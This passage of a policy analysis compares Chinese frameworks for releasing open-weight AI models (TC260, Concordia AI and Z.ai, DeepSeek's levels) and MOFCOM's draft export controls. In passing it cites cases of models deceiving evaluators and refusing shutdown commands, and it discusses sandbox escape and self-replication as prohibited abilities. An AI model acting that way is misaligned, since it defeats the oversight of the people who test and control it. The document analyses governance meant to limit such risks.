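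TC260's response to the abuse of open models is mild. According to Tse and colleagues, it asks developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. This information would help a bank that downloads a model, but a criminal would ignore the list of prohibited uses. TC260 does not ask developers to keep a model closed to prevent criminals from downloading it. Tse and colleagues attribute these requests to version 2.0 but cite version 3.0, so TC260 probably kept them.

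Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, calls the separate treatment of AI agents and robots the biggest structural change. An appendix recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. It also recommends that a person approve risky operations, and that whoever retires an agent cancel its credentials and stop any remaining processes. TC260 also discusses real cases, including models that deceived their evaluators and refused commands to shut down.

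These measures depend on a cooperative operator, such as a company that runs an agent on K3. Someone with an altered copy of K3 can skip them. A scale of five risk levels, with detailed rules for each industry, is a more promising addition. Regulators could use such a scale to decide which weights a company may publish, but OhmyNews does not describe any rule that does this. It does report that version 3.0 lists supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk in their own right. TC260 may therefore be reluctant to recommend new restrictions on access.

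None of the framework's three versions is legally binding. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the contents of version 3.0 as recommendations the day after its release, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The framework can still gain force indirectly. TC260 wrote it with 26 research institutes, universities and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to OhmyNews, the framework's ideas pass into national standards, then industry rules, and finally companies' own procedures. But many Chinese national standards are voluntary, so a developer may never be legally required to follow them.

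### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is much more specific about open weights. It accompanies a general risk framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Many measures in the general framework, such as checking customers' identities or withdrawing a release, rely on the developer's control over the model. Tse and colleagues identify, stage by stage, which of its measures fail once weights are public, and propose substitutes. They describe the result as technical safety guidelines for the open-source community, which is almost the same wording that China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan used without defining it.

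| Stage | What the developer does | What changes with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Lists the ways a model could cause harm | The list includes hidden use, removable safeguards and unlabelled AI content |
| Risk thresholds | Sets red lines and yellow lines | A lower level of ability is enough to cross them |
| Risk analysis | Tests whether the model has crossed a line | Tests cover altered copies as well as the original |
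| Risk evaluation | Puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone | The result depends on whether safeguards survive retraining |
| Risk mitigation | Reduces the risk to an acceptable level | Most of the work has to happen before release |
| Risk governance | Decides who is responsible for what | Hosts, download sites and companies that adapt the model need procedures too |

A red line is an outcome that must not occur, and a yellow line is an early warning that triggers stricter measures. Tse and colleagues take both from the general framework, which has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Their own list of risks leaves out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

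To decide how close a release comes to a red line, the developer considers four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where people run the model and under what rules. A hospital with trained staff and a hobbyist with no oversight can download the same weights.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, from a malicious user to a fault in the model.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without safeguards, including anything a well-funded team could get out of it by retraining.
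- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. It improves when, for example, hospitals repair their software faster or DNA suppliers screen suspicious orders.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what resilience can absorb. Tse and colleagues call this a holistic judgment and offer no formula for it.

The first three dimensions also explain why they want stricter triggers for open weights. Controls on a hosted model reduce the risk, so a developer may tolerate a model with some ability to break into old hospital software. Publishing the weights removes those controls and gives every kind of attacker access at once, so the developer should treat a downloadable model as dangerous at a lower level of ability. Unskilled attackers can also use copies that a professional team has altered, which weakens Tse and colleagues'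 claim that mainly well-resourced actors would misuse the largest models.

Resilience is harder to apply. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society at once, and the framework doesn't resolve which one should set the limit. A release that banks in Singapore could withstand might be too dangerous for clinics in a country with hardly any security staff. Developers will publish very little at the frontier if the least protected country sets the limit. If the developer's own country sets it, the countries that open source is meant to help bear a risk that nobody has assessed for them.

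Much of the practical advice concerns steps before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Developers should also estimate the safety gap, the difference between how the model behaves with and without its safeguards. That gap tends to grow with model size, so a company planning a very large model should allow for it before training begins.

After training the model, the developer should attack it as an opponent would, by retraining copies for hacking or biology, and give auditors full access to the weights. It should also assess the model's marginal risk. A model more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that is about as capable needs standardised tests, and one that is far less capable needs only light checks. If the developer later changes the training data, the model's design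 or its ability to use tools, it should repeat the affected tests.

The evaluation results place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can release a green model in full if altered versions would also be acceptable. The developer should consider a limited or gradual release for a yellow model, for instance to vetted researchers or through an API. A red model stays unpublished until it passes a new evaluation. If a published model turns out to be red, only other people's defences can limit the damage.

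Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights last. This order gives testers time to find problems while Z.ai can still act on them. But it doesn't make publishing the weights any easier to reverse, so its value depends on whether bad results would have stopped the release.

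The framework can do less after a model is released. Developers can look for altered versions on public sites, embed marks in the weights to help trace copies, and study abuse of similar hosted models for clues. Download sites and hosting companies can check their customers' identities. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would still miss much of the use, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies a model to do harm.

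### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy. The company had earlier described openness as a way to promote "technological inclusivity", and the policy reaffirms its commitment to open weights. But DeepSeek now accepts that it may have to keep some models closed. The fullest account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), written for the technology site Zhidx.

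The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes, for example, a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. Once the weights are public, a model's inclinations are weaker evidence about misuse, because anyone who retrains the model can change them.

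DeepSeek then compares the model with a reference set of open-weight models and another of frontier models, and assigns a level in each area.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; tests without guardrails; approval by the ethics committee. DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
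| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a documented margin of safety; the committee must also approve |

The comparison is made separately for each area, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still reach L3 in cyber. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) stresses this and also explains that DeepSeek decides on downloads and hosted access separately, so approval for the website or the API doesn't authorise publication of the weights.

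DeepSeek tests models it may release openly with its service's outer filters switched off, which is a clear improvement on testing only the company's chatbot. 刘 reports that every model intended for open release will go through these tests in all four areas, and 程 lists them among the conditions for L2. The tests seem less demanding than what Tse and colleagues recommend, because they show only what people get if they run the downloaded model unchanged. To learn what a determined attacker could get from it, DeepSeek would also have to retrain a copy for harmful purposes.

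The margin of safety at L3 is the gap between the red line and the risk that remains after all safeguards. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes the required margin as "sufficient", but neither it nor 程 gives a size, and 程 asks how anyone would quantify one. DeepSeek acknowledges, in a passage quoted by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

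Parts of the policy closely resemble the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework. The two documents list nearly identical benefits of openness, and both state that the question is usually which release channel to use rather than whether to release at all. Chinese developers may be moving towards a common approach, with Concordia AI as the main link between them.

### One model under both schemes

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron. It matches the best open-weight models in biology but trails the best closed ones, while in cyber it matches the best closed models. It is unremarkable at manipulation and shows no special tendency to escape human control.

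Under DeepSeek's policy, Heron is at L2 in biology, L3 in cyber and L1 in the other two areas. The company tests it with the filters off. For biology, it does a red-line analysis, applies safeguards that will last after release and seeks the committee's approval. For cyber, it must also document a margin of safety. A good result in biology does not compensate for a missing margin in cyber because, according to Inc. Russia, reaching the closed frontier in a single area triggers the strictest conditions.

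If the company cannot show the margin, it does not release the weights. It may still sell access to Heron through its API, where it can block requests for help with attacks. It could also remove some of Heron's hacking ability and test the new version. If that version falls just below the best closed models, it is at L2, and the company no longer has to meet the special condition for L3.

Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, the company first lists how people could misuse Heron in biology and cyber, and sets lower triggers than it would for a hosted model. It then retrains copies of Heron for both kinds of misuse. In biology, the marginal risk may be small because equally good models are already available for download. In cyber, matching the best closed models calls for standardised tests but doesn't by itself create a presumption against release.

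The zone depends on what the altered copies can do and how well the world can defend itself. If a retrained Heron could disable a hospital network and most hospitals had no defence, the company should place it in the red zone and withhold the weights. If precautions made the danger tolerable, Heron would be in the yellow zone, and the company might release it first to vetted security companies. It could then publish the weights in full if their evaluations went well.

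The two schemes could lead to different decisions. DeepSeek's policy is stricter at first, because anyone who wants to publish a model that matches the closed frontier bears the burden of proof. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework has the more realistic test. Under it, a modest cut in Heron's benchmark score would not help the company if a retrained copy remained equally dangerous.

### Levels that move with the competition

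Suppose now that the company leaves Heron unchanged for a year. American companies release closed models that are better at hacking, so Heron drops to L2 in cyber. Then a rival publishes an open-weight model that beats it in cyber and biology, and Heron drops to L1. This assumes that DeepSeek keeps its reference sets up to date, as it presumably must. The company could now publish Heron after an ordinary safety assessment, without a red-line analysis, even though it can still break into the same networks.

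The think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones. Under that approach, Heron's level would depend on a fixed test, such as whether it can take over a typical hospital network. Its level would change only if hospitals improved their defences or somebody found new ways to use the model.

There is a good case for relative levels, however. As the argument from marginal risk implies, withholding Heron achieves little once a stronger model is free to download. Developers can also measure relative ability fairly easily by giving several models the same test, whereas nobody knows exactly what score in biology corresponds to an unacceptable chance of a disaster. Other safety frameworks use similar comparisons. One that METR (2025) published requires unreleased weights to be protected from theft only if the model is at least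 as capable as some open-weight model on the market.

DeepSeek's policy also includes an absolute limit. Its relative levels determine which models need a red-line analysis, but the red line itself doesn't have to move when a rival releases a model. If every company followed the policy, any model that set a new record for open weights would have to pass that analysis before release. The general level of danger could then rise only as far as some company's red lines allowed.

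But the protection depends on the least careful leading company. If one company publishes a dangerous model by mistake, or has no policy at all, every model weaker than that one drops to L1 for DeepSeek. Many small increases could have the same effect. 程 reports that DeepSeek records the marginal and cumulative contribution of each release, and Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds as contributions add up. A record of cumulative risk would help a careful committee notice the problem, but neither document specifies how much cumulative risk is too much.

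A better rule would require a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, even if stronger open models already exist. The company could still conclude that publication adds little risk, but it would have to make that argument for the particular model.

### Who checks the developer

DeepSeek decides for itself whether a model has met the conditions. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. Several members presumably want the company to release competitive models on time, and the committee's evidence for a margin of safety stays in internal records. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the document as an internal policy, and 刘 doubts that companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial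 interests.

程 reports that DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release, summarising the test results and giving the reasons for the release decision. This would be a marked change from earlier practice. In 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a source who said that the company had tested for such risks internally, at a time when Chinese companies did not announce their findings. Actualno reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis later counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31. Many of the 857 models were too weak to need much testing, but the count still suggests that publishing results has been rare.

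DeepSeek has also paid for an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which appeared in late November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. These are good terms, but DeepSeek still chose the evaluator. The version number suggests that the model dated from mid-August, so the report probably came too late to affect its release. Concordia AI has also influenced several of the Chinese frameworks, which helps to spread consistent methods but could also spread any mistakes in them.

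*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the American company Thinking Machines, shows how a developer can involve outsiders earlier. The company gave four organisations access to its Inkling model before deploying it. Their evaluations covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and cyber risks, and signs of loss of control. Thinking Machines still made the final decision, but it had the results while it could keep the weights private. DeepSeek could promise the same for every L2 and L3 model, and could publish the evaluator's opinion on the margin of safety even if the details must stay secret.

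### What Chinese companies have held back

Chinese developers had withheld or weakened models before DeepSeek announced its levels. Their safety and commercial reasons are hard to separate, because withholding a model stops attackers from downloading it and competitors from hosting it.

Alibaba seems to have kept some Qwen models closed mostly for commercial reasons. It charged for access to several closed flagship models, then published the weights of a newer one, Qwen3.8-Max. If Alibaba had kept the earlier models closed mainly for fear of misuse, it would have needed a new safeguard before publishing their successor. The downloadable version lacks the ability to interpret images, which is valuable to customers but has no obvious connection with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

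Reducing a model's hacking skills is better evidence of concern about misuse. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent, which runs WeChat, have both released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, in Tencent's case Hy4. The report does not explain how the companies did this or how large the reductions were, so it is unclear whether an attacker would notice much difference or could restore the skills by retraining.

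When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights for up to two weeks while it tried to make the model less useful for attacks without making it less useful for defence. Inc. Russia reports that Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to give safety as the reason for a delay. On its hosted service, Z.ai blocks higher-risk requests and reserves the most sensitive functions for verified users. It also offers free security audits to software projects.

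Two weeks gives a hospital little time to improve its defences. GLM-5.3's results on Anthropic's later test suggest that the model kept considerable ability despite whatever Z.ai did before publishing it. The restrictions on the hosted service may have been partly a marketing measure. Z.ai advertised the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities and required customers to apply for its most sensitive functions.

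Moonshot has disclosed the most about how it reduced a model's hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the simulated environments in which the model practised, but kept general programming material. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the scores.

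The result suggests that developers can reduce a model's hacking skill by changing its training, but only to a limited extent if they want it to remain a good programmer. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so publishing it would give attackers a stronger model than the one they could already download from Moonshot, though weaker than Moonshot could have made it. Moonshot's scores also don't show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by retraining the model on hacking material, which Tse and colleagues would want tested.

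Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this is another relative standard. It would allow Moonshot to release weights that match the best existing model, including a closed one, and the limit rises whenever a competitor advances the frontier. DeepSeek's L3 is stricter on this point because it requires a margin of safety even for a model that only equals the frontier.

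Moonshot gave up some performance that it could have advertised, which makes its safety motive more credible than Alibaba's. But legal concerns may also have influenced Moonshot, which announced the reduction a week after China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for discovering vulnerabilities.

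## Release under state export licensing

DeepSeek's levels and Moonshot's changes to its training apply only to the companies that adopted them, so a competitor can still publish a model that either would have held back. A government can bind every developer in the country, which is the main argument for letting the state decide which frontier technology may go abroad. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, moved towards that position in October 2026, when it proposed adding AI models to its catalogue of export-controlled technologies.

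The United States had already tried something similar on 12 June 2026, when its Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions soon afterwards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order was new in claiming control over a model itself and in counting giving someone access to it as an export. MOFCOM takes almost the opposite view of access, which is a clue to what its rules are for.

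### Why earlier rules hardly touched downloads

China has regulated generative AI since 15 August 2023, when interim measures from the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies took effect. According to a draft prospectus on the Hong Kong stock exchange's site, the measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public inside China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm.

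According to this summary, a company would need an assessment before opening a chatbot to users in China, but not before uploading the same model to Hugging Face for users abroad, because posting weights on a foreign website is not a service to the Chinese public.

Export law was the other possible obstacle. Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (the prohibited class) or may export only with a licence (the restricted class). Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Beijing next revised the catalogue in 2023 and 2025. The 2025 revision covered battery materials, lithium and gallium, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export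 Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025).

Companies may freely export anything outside the catalogue but must register the contract. That requirement suits a sale to a foreign buyer much better than an upload, which has no particular buyer and usually no contract beyond a public licence.

### From the July meetings to the October draft

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported on MOFCOM's meetings with AI companies. According to passages Webster quotes in Transpacifica, Reuters's sources said any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether or when they would take effect.

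*Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the risk intelligence company RANE, reports that officials at the talks also discussed requiring licences for advanced models, making the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law, and restricting the funding of AI start-ups. RANE describes GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's later test, in which GLM-5.2 never took full control of a program, suggests a wider gap.

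*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the American advocacy think tank FDD, took the meetings as a sign that Beijing was worried about hacking. That may be right, but rules against leaks and limits on funding would help keep valuable technology in China while doing little to stop hackers.

The talks did not stop Moonshot and Alibaba from publishing the weights of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max in the following weeks.

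On 16 October MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48. It proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Six of the AI entries are prohibited technologies and 17 are restricted, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm.

The additions are proposals, but the announcement also created a duty that applied from the same day. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with MOFCOM. The duty covers four situations:

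- The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- The exporter authorises someone abroad to use technology held in China.
- A foreigner becomes the owner or actual controller of the technology.
- MOFCOM specifies another case by notice.

Exporters must also register transfers they had begun but not completed. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that they must state the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the export's expected value. Registering does not give them a licence, and MOFCOM leaves exporters to judge whether their technology is on the list.

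The safer reading is that a company has to register before it uploads new weights, because Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of the second situation, and an open licence authorises people everywhere to use the model. However, the developer could not name the recipient or put a value on the export. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) points out that the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which it suggests may be meant for open-source releases. It says it knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and suggests that MOFCOM wants better data before deciding what to license.

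The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version appears to have followed. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), which the American law firm Akin posted on 20 November, still treats the additions as proposals and states that both the range of technologies and the activities that companies must register are unsettled.

### What would need a licence

The most important entry for open-weight models is in the restricted class. It covers the "core technology" of large models, which includes weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three conditions:

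- **Computing power:** its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs.
- **Size:** it has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Rank:** its abilities have reached a "globally leading level" (全球领先水平), which a note defines as the world's top ten.

The draft has a separate entry for models trained on "important data", a legal category of information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. The Straits Times treats the two entries as a single condition, under which a 2-trillion-parameter model would need a licence only if its developer had also used such data. Both law firms treat size alone as sufficient, and their reading is probably right because they go through the draft entry by entry.

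No Chinese developer has yet reached the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, according to ChinaTalk, which uses Epoch AI's estimates to put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the limit. The same threshold appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in California's law SB 53, and in an American export rule that the government issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May. A MOFCOM website has a Chinese translation of the American export rule, also dated May 2025. That rule controlled only closed weights, whereas MOFCOM's draft also covers weights that a developer intends to publish.

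Size matters more in practice because of how Chinese companies build their models. Many use mixture of experts, the design that activates only some of a model's parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion of them for each token. By this formula, it would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 175 trillion tokens, while a model of the same size that used all its parameters would reach that level after about 7 trillion. A threshold based only on training compute would therefore miss very large Chinese models for years.

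ChinaTalk finds only four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. That number should rise soon, because Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But a developer that wanted to avoid the paperwork could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters instead.

The ranking condition is much broader. According to ChinaTalk, it refers to "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, without naming any. The ranking can concern overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or "other" qualities. A cheap, mediocre model could qualify because many people use it. A model could also qualify because it is among the ten safest in the world, which is an odd reason to restrict it if the purpose is to prevent harm.

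### What companies could not export at all

The prohibited class includes AI for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville, who analyses Chinese AI policy at the Australian think tank ASPI, says the entry covers AI with high success rates at producing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, replicating itself, and escaping from sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test models. A model that escapes its sandbox and copies itself to other machines could be dangerous even if nobody had asked it to attack anything.

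Three other kinds of AI technology are on the prohibited list:

- models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category than important data
- high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work
- certain systems for checking whether data crossing China's border contains fakes

AI that helps people find vulnerabilities is restricted rather than prohibited. MOFCOM presumably listed it separately from malicious code because defenders need to find flaws too. But a model that is good at finding flaws is often good at exploiting them, as GLM-5.3's results suggest, so one model could fall under both entries. In that case the prohibition would presumably prevail.

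None of the AI entries that Akin lists covers assistance with biological or chemical weapons. The draft does prohibit exporting certain techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but it lists them under biomedicine. A model would not need a licence just because it could explain similar techniques to a novice, although it might need one because of its size.

### What stays outside the controls

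Technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt. Akin applies this exemption to every AI entry, including the prohibited ones.

A developer also does not need a licence to let foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, app, website or other online software, or run a lightweight version on their own devices. MOFCOM's test is whether the restricted technology itself moves from China to another country, and API customers never receive the weights. Under the American order of June, by contrast, foreigners could not use Anthropic's models even though the weights never left the company.

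The automatic licence falls between full control and exemption, and is meant to be granted on filing. MOFCOM's spokesperson, in answers reprinted by IT之家, described the aim as 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". Automatic licences would be available when a company makes AI technology open source, builds its own computing centre abroad, has chips manufactured abroad, does joint research with foreign resources or takes part in setting international standards. The spokesperson also promised more "convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need to share technology and build capacity.

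### Four models under the draft

| Model | Class | Could the developer publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, already public | Would be restricted, but exempt | They are already out, and no licence is needed |
| Unreleased open model with 3 trillion parameters | Restricted | Yes, with an automatic licence |
| Smaller open model, eighth on one leaderboard | Probably restricted | Yes, with an automatic licence if the leaderboard counts |
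| Open model with prohibited cyber ability | Prohibited | Apparently not |

Kimi K3 is well over the size limit, but anyone may go on copying it because Moonshot published it before the draft appeared. The exemption covers only what Moonshot has made public, so K3's training code and any unpublished checkpoints would still be restricted if a foreign company wanted to buy them. GLM-5.3's weights would also be exempt, even if the model were good enough at hacking to be in the prohibited class, because Z.ai has already released them.

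The 3-trillion-parameter model is restricted regardless of its capabilities. Its developer would have to report the planned release and obtain an automatic licence before uploading the weights. The developer probably could not avoid this by arguing that open-source technology is exempt. The exemption applies to technology that is already public, and a special licence for open-sourcing would have no purpose if the upload itself were exempt.

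How long the licence would take is unknown. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. China has used automatic licences for imports of goods since 2004, and those usually take ten working days. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) cautions, in discussing the biomedicine entries, that exporters still need approval even when it is automatic. MOFCOM has not announced any safety test as a condition of the licence. If filing is enough to obtain one, the developer could publish this model without anyone testing whether it helps people make weapons.

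The same developer would find it harder to supply the weights selectively. If it wanted to provide them privately to one hospital group in Kenya, under a contract that forbade further copying, it would need an ordinary licence, because MOFCOM's list of conveniences does not clearly cover such a deal, unless joint research or WAICO membership opened an easier route. Releasing the weights to everyone could therefore be simpler than giving them to one vetted customer. Supplying them to a single trusted host in each country would also become harder for the same reason.

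**The smaller model** is a case where it is uncertain how the ranking condition would apply. Suppose it has 300 billion parameters and ranks eighth by usage on OpenRouter. Colville points out that Xinhua and People's Daily both cite OpenRouter's rankings as a sign of Chinese success abroad, so officials might accept OpenRouter as a mainstream platform. If they do, the model would be restricted even if it ranks far below the top ten for ability.

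Akin reports that the ranking applies at the time of export. A developer that publishes weights on launch day may escape the condition because the model has not yet been ranked. If a developer offers an API first and publishes the weights a few weeks later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, the model may be ranked before its weights are released. The draft would then require an extra step from the more cautious developer. With an automatic licence the step may be small, but a developer in a hurry would still have a reason to avoid it.

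The draft rules could also restrict software around a model. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system that makes models run more efficiently. It speeds up DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was then first on OpenRouter's list, and the draft covers such technology when it belongs to a top-ten model. Colville concludes that nobody outside the ministries can tell whether DeepInfer would have needed a licence under the new rules.

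Security would take priority over openness for **a model with prohibited cyber ability**. Akin reports that automatic licences are for the restricted class. The spokesperson was less exact, promising them for making "AI technology" open source without mentioning a class. But prohibited technologies cannot receive an export licence at all, so MOFCOM could not grant one automatically. The developer would have to keep the weights in China or remove enough of the dangerous ability to bring the model below the threshold, much as Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of K3.1 Pro.

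It might not be able to offer the model to foreigners through an API either. MOFCOM's assurance about APIs mentions restricted models but not prohibited ones.

The ban is stricter than DeepSeek's policy because it has no exception for a documented margin of safety, but it has weak points. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to classify technology by its measured performance, actual functions and intended use, so the developer of a general-purpose model could argue that it had built a programming assistant, not a technology for generating malware. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether a developer must test the model with its safeguards removed. If not, a model could pass merely because it refuses to write malware.

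The ban also cannot reverse a mistaken release. The government can punish a company that uploads a prohibited model, but other people could cite the exemption for public technology when they share copies, unless the final rules exclude unlawfully released weights.

### What the draft is for

MOFCOM presents the AI controls as a matter of both safety and openness. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other "malicious entities" could use the prohibited cyber technology against infrastructure and government systems, and said China wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The phrase on human control matches Xi's Chinese wording in Shanghai, as does the heading of the next part of the answer, on encouraging open source, openness, cooperation and sharing. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state media outlet Global Times, repeats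 both aims in English.

The spokesperson also used the term 失控, "loss of control", but not always to mean an AI system escaping human direction. When explaining the whole package, the spokesperson spoke of preventing 技术失控和不当扩散, "loss of control of technology and improper proliferation". Because the package includes solar cells, which do not act by themselves, the phrase there must mean China losing control of who has its technology. A later passage on international cooperation mentions the "proliferation and loss of control" of AI technology, which could have either meaning.

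Other observers see the controls mainly as a defence of Chinese intellectual property. ChinaTalk links the entries on frontier models, chip design, memory chips and computing clusters to this purpose. It links those on sensitive data, cyber abilities and minority languages to state security, and places detectors of AI-generated content and agents somewhere in between. It adds that Xi connected the two purposes in 2020, when he said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

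Some Chinese commentary openly supports this interpretation. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* give "preventing the outflow of core technologies" as one reason for updating the catalogue. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a Hong Kong commentary that approves of the rules, goes further, describing a China that once feared foreign embargoes but now has leverage of its own, with controls on AI and solar technology as a counterweight to American chip controls.

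The individual provisions fit these purposes to different degrees:

| Provision | Does it help to prevent misuse? | Does it protect Chinese technology or create leverage? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on malicious-code technology | Yes, directly | Very little |
| Licences for tools that find vulnerabilities | Yes, if officials check the buyer | Somewhat, since the tools are valuable |
| Licences for the largest models | Partly, because size is a rough guide to ability | Yes |
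| Licences for models in a top ten for usage or training efficiency | Hardly | Yes |
| Licences for chip designs and cluster technology | Hardly | Yes |
| Registration when a foreigner takes control of technology | Hardly | Yes |
| No licence for APIs and apps | Partly, because the developer can still monitor users | Yes, because customers never receive the technology |
| Automatic licences for open-source release | Not without a safety test | They give information and an option to intervene |

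The registration rule on foreign control follows Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to the purchase in December 2025. After MOFCOM examined the deal, a security review led by China's planning commission forced the companies to reverse it. ChinaTalk argues that the new rules would let Beijing use export controls to stop a similar sale, even if the start-up had moved abroad. Stopping a sale would not prevent criminals from using the start-up's agents.

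Neither explanation fits the automatic licence for open releases well. A government worried mainly about misuse would want to know what a model can do before letting anyone download it, and one trying mainly to protect intellectual property would be unlikely to let companies publish weights, which gives foreign competitors the finished model for free. The licence makes more sense as a compromise with companies and officials who want Chinese models to spread. MOFCOM learns about each major release in advance and gains the legal means to block it, though it does not normally do so.

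Colville similarly thinks that MOFCOM's priority is to monitor releases, but that it has also created leverage it could use later to delay, block or redirect them. He contrasts this with the rare earth controls of April 2025, when MOFCOM disrupted world supply by processing ordinary licences slowly. An automatic licence is supposed to prevent such delays, but whether it does depends on rules MOFCOM has not yet published, such as its deadline for answering and its grounds for refusal.

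Most of the AI entries serve to keep technology in China or to track it as it leaves. Only the two cyber entries are aimed at preventing misuse, and of those two, only the ban could stop an open release if automatic licences work as promised.

### What the rules could cost foreign users

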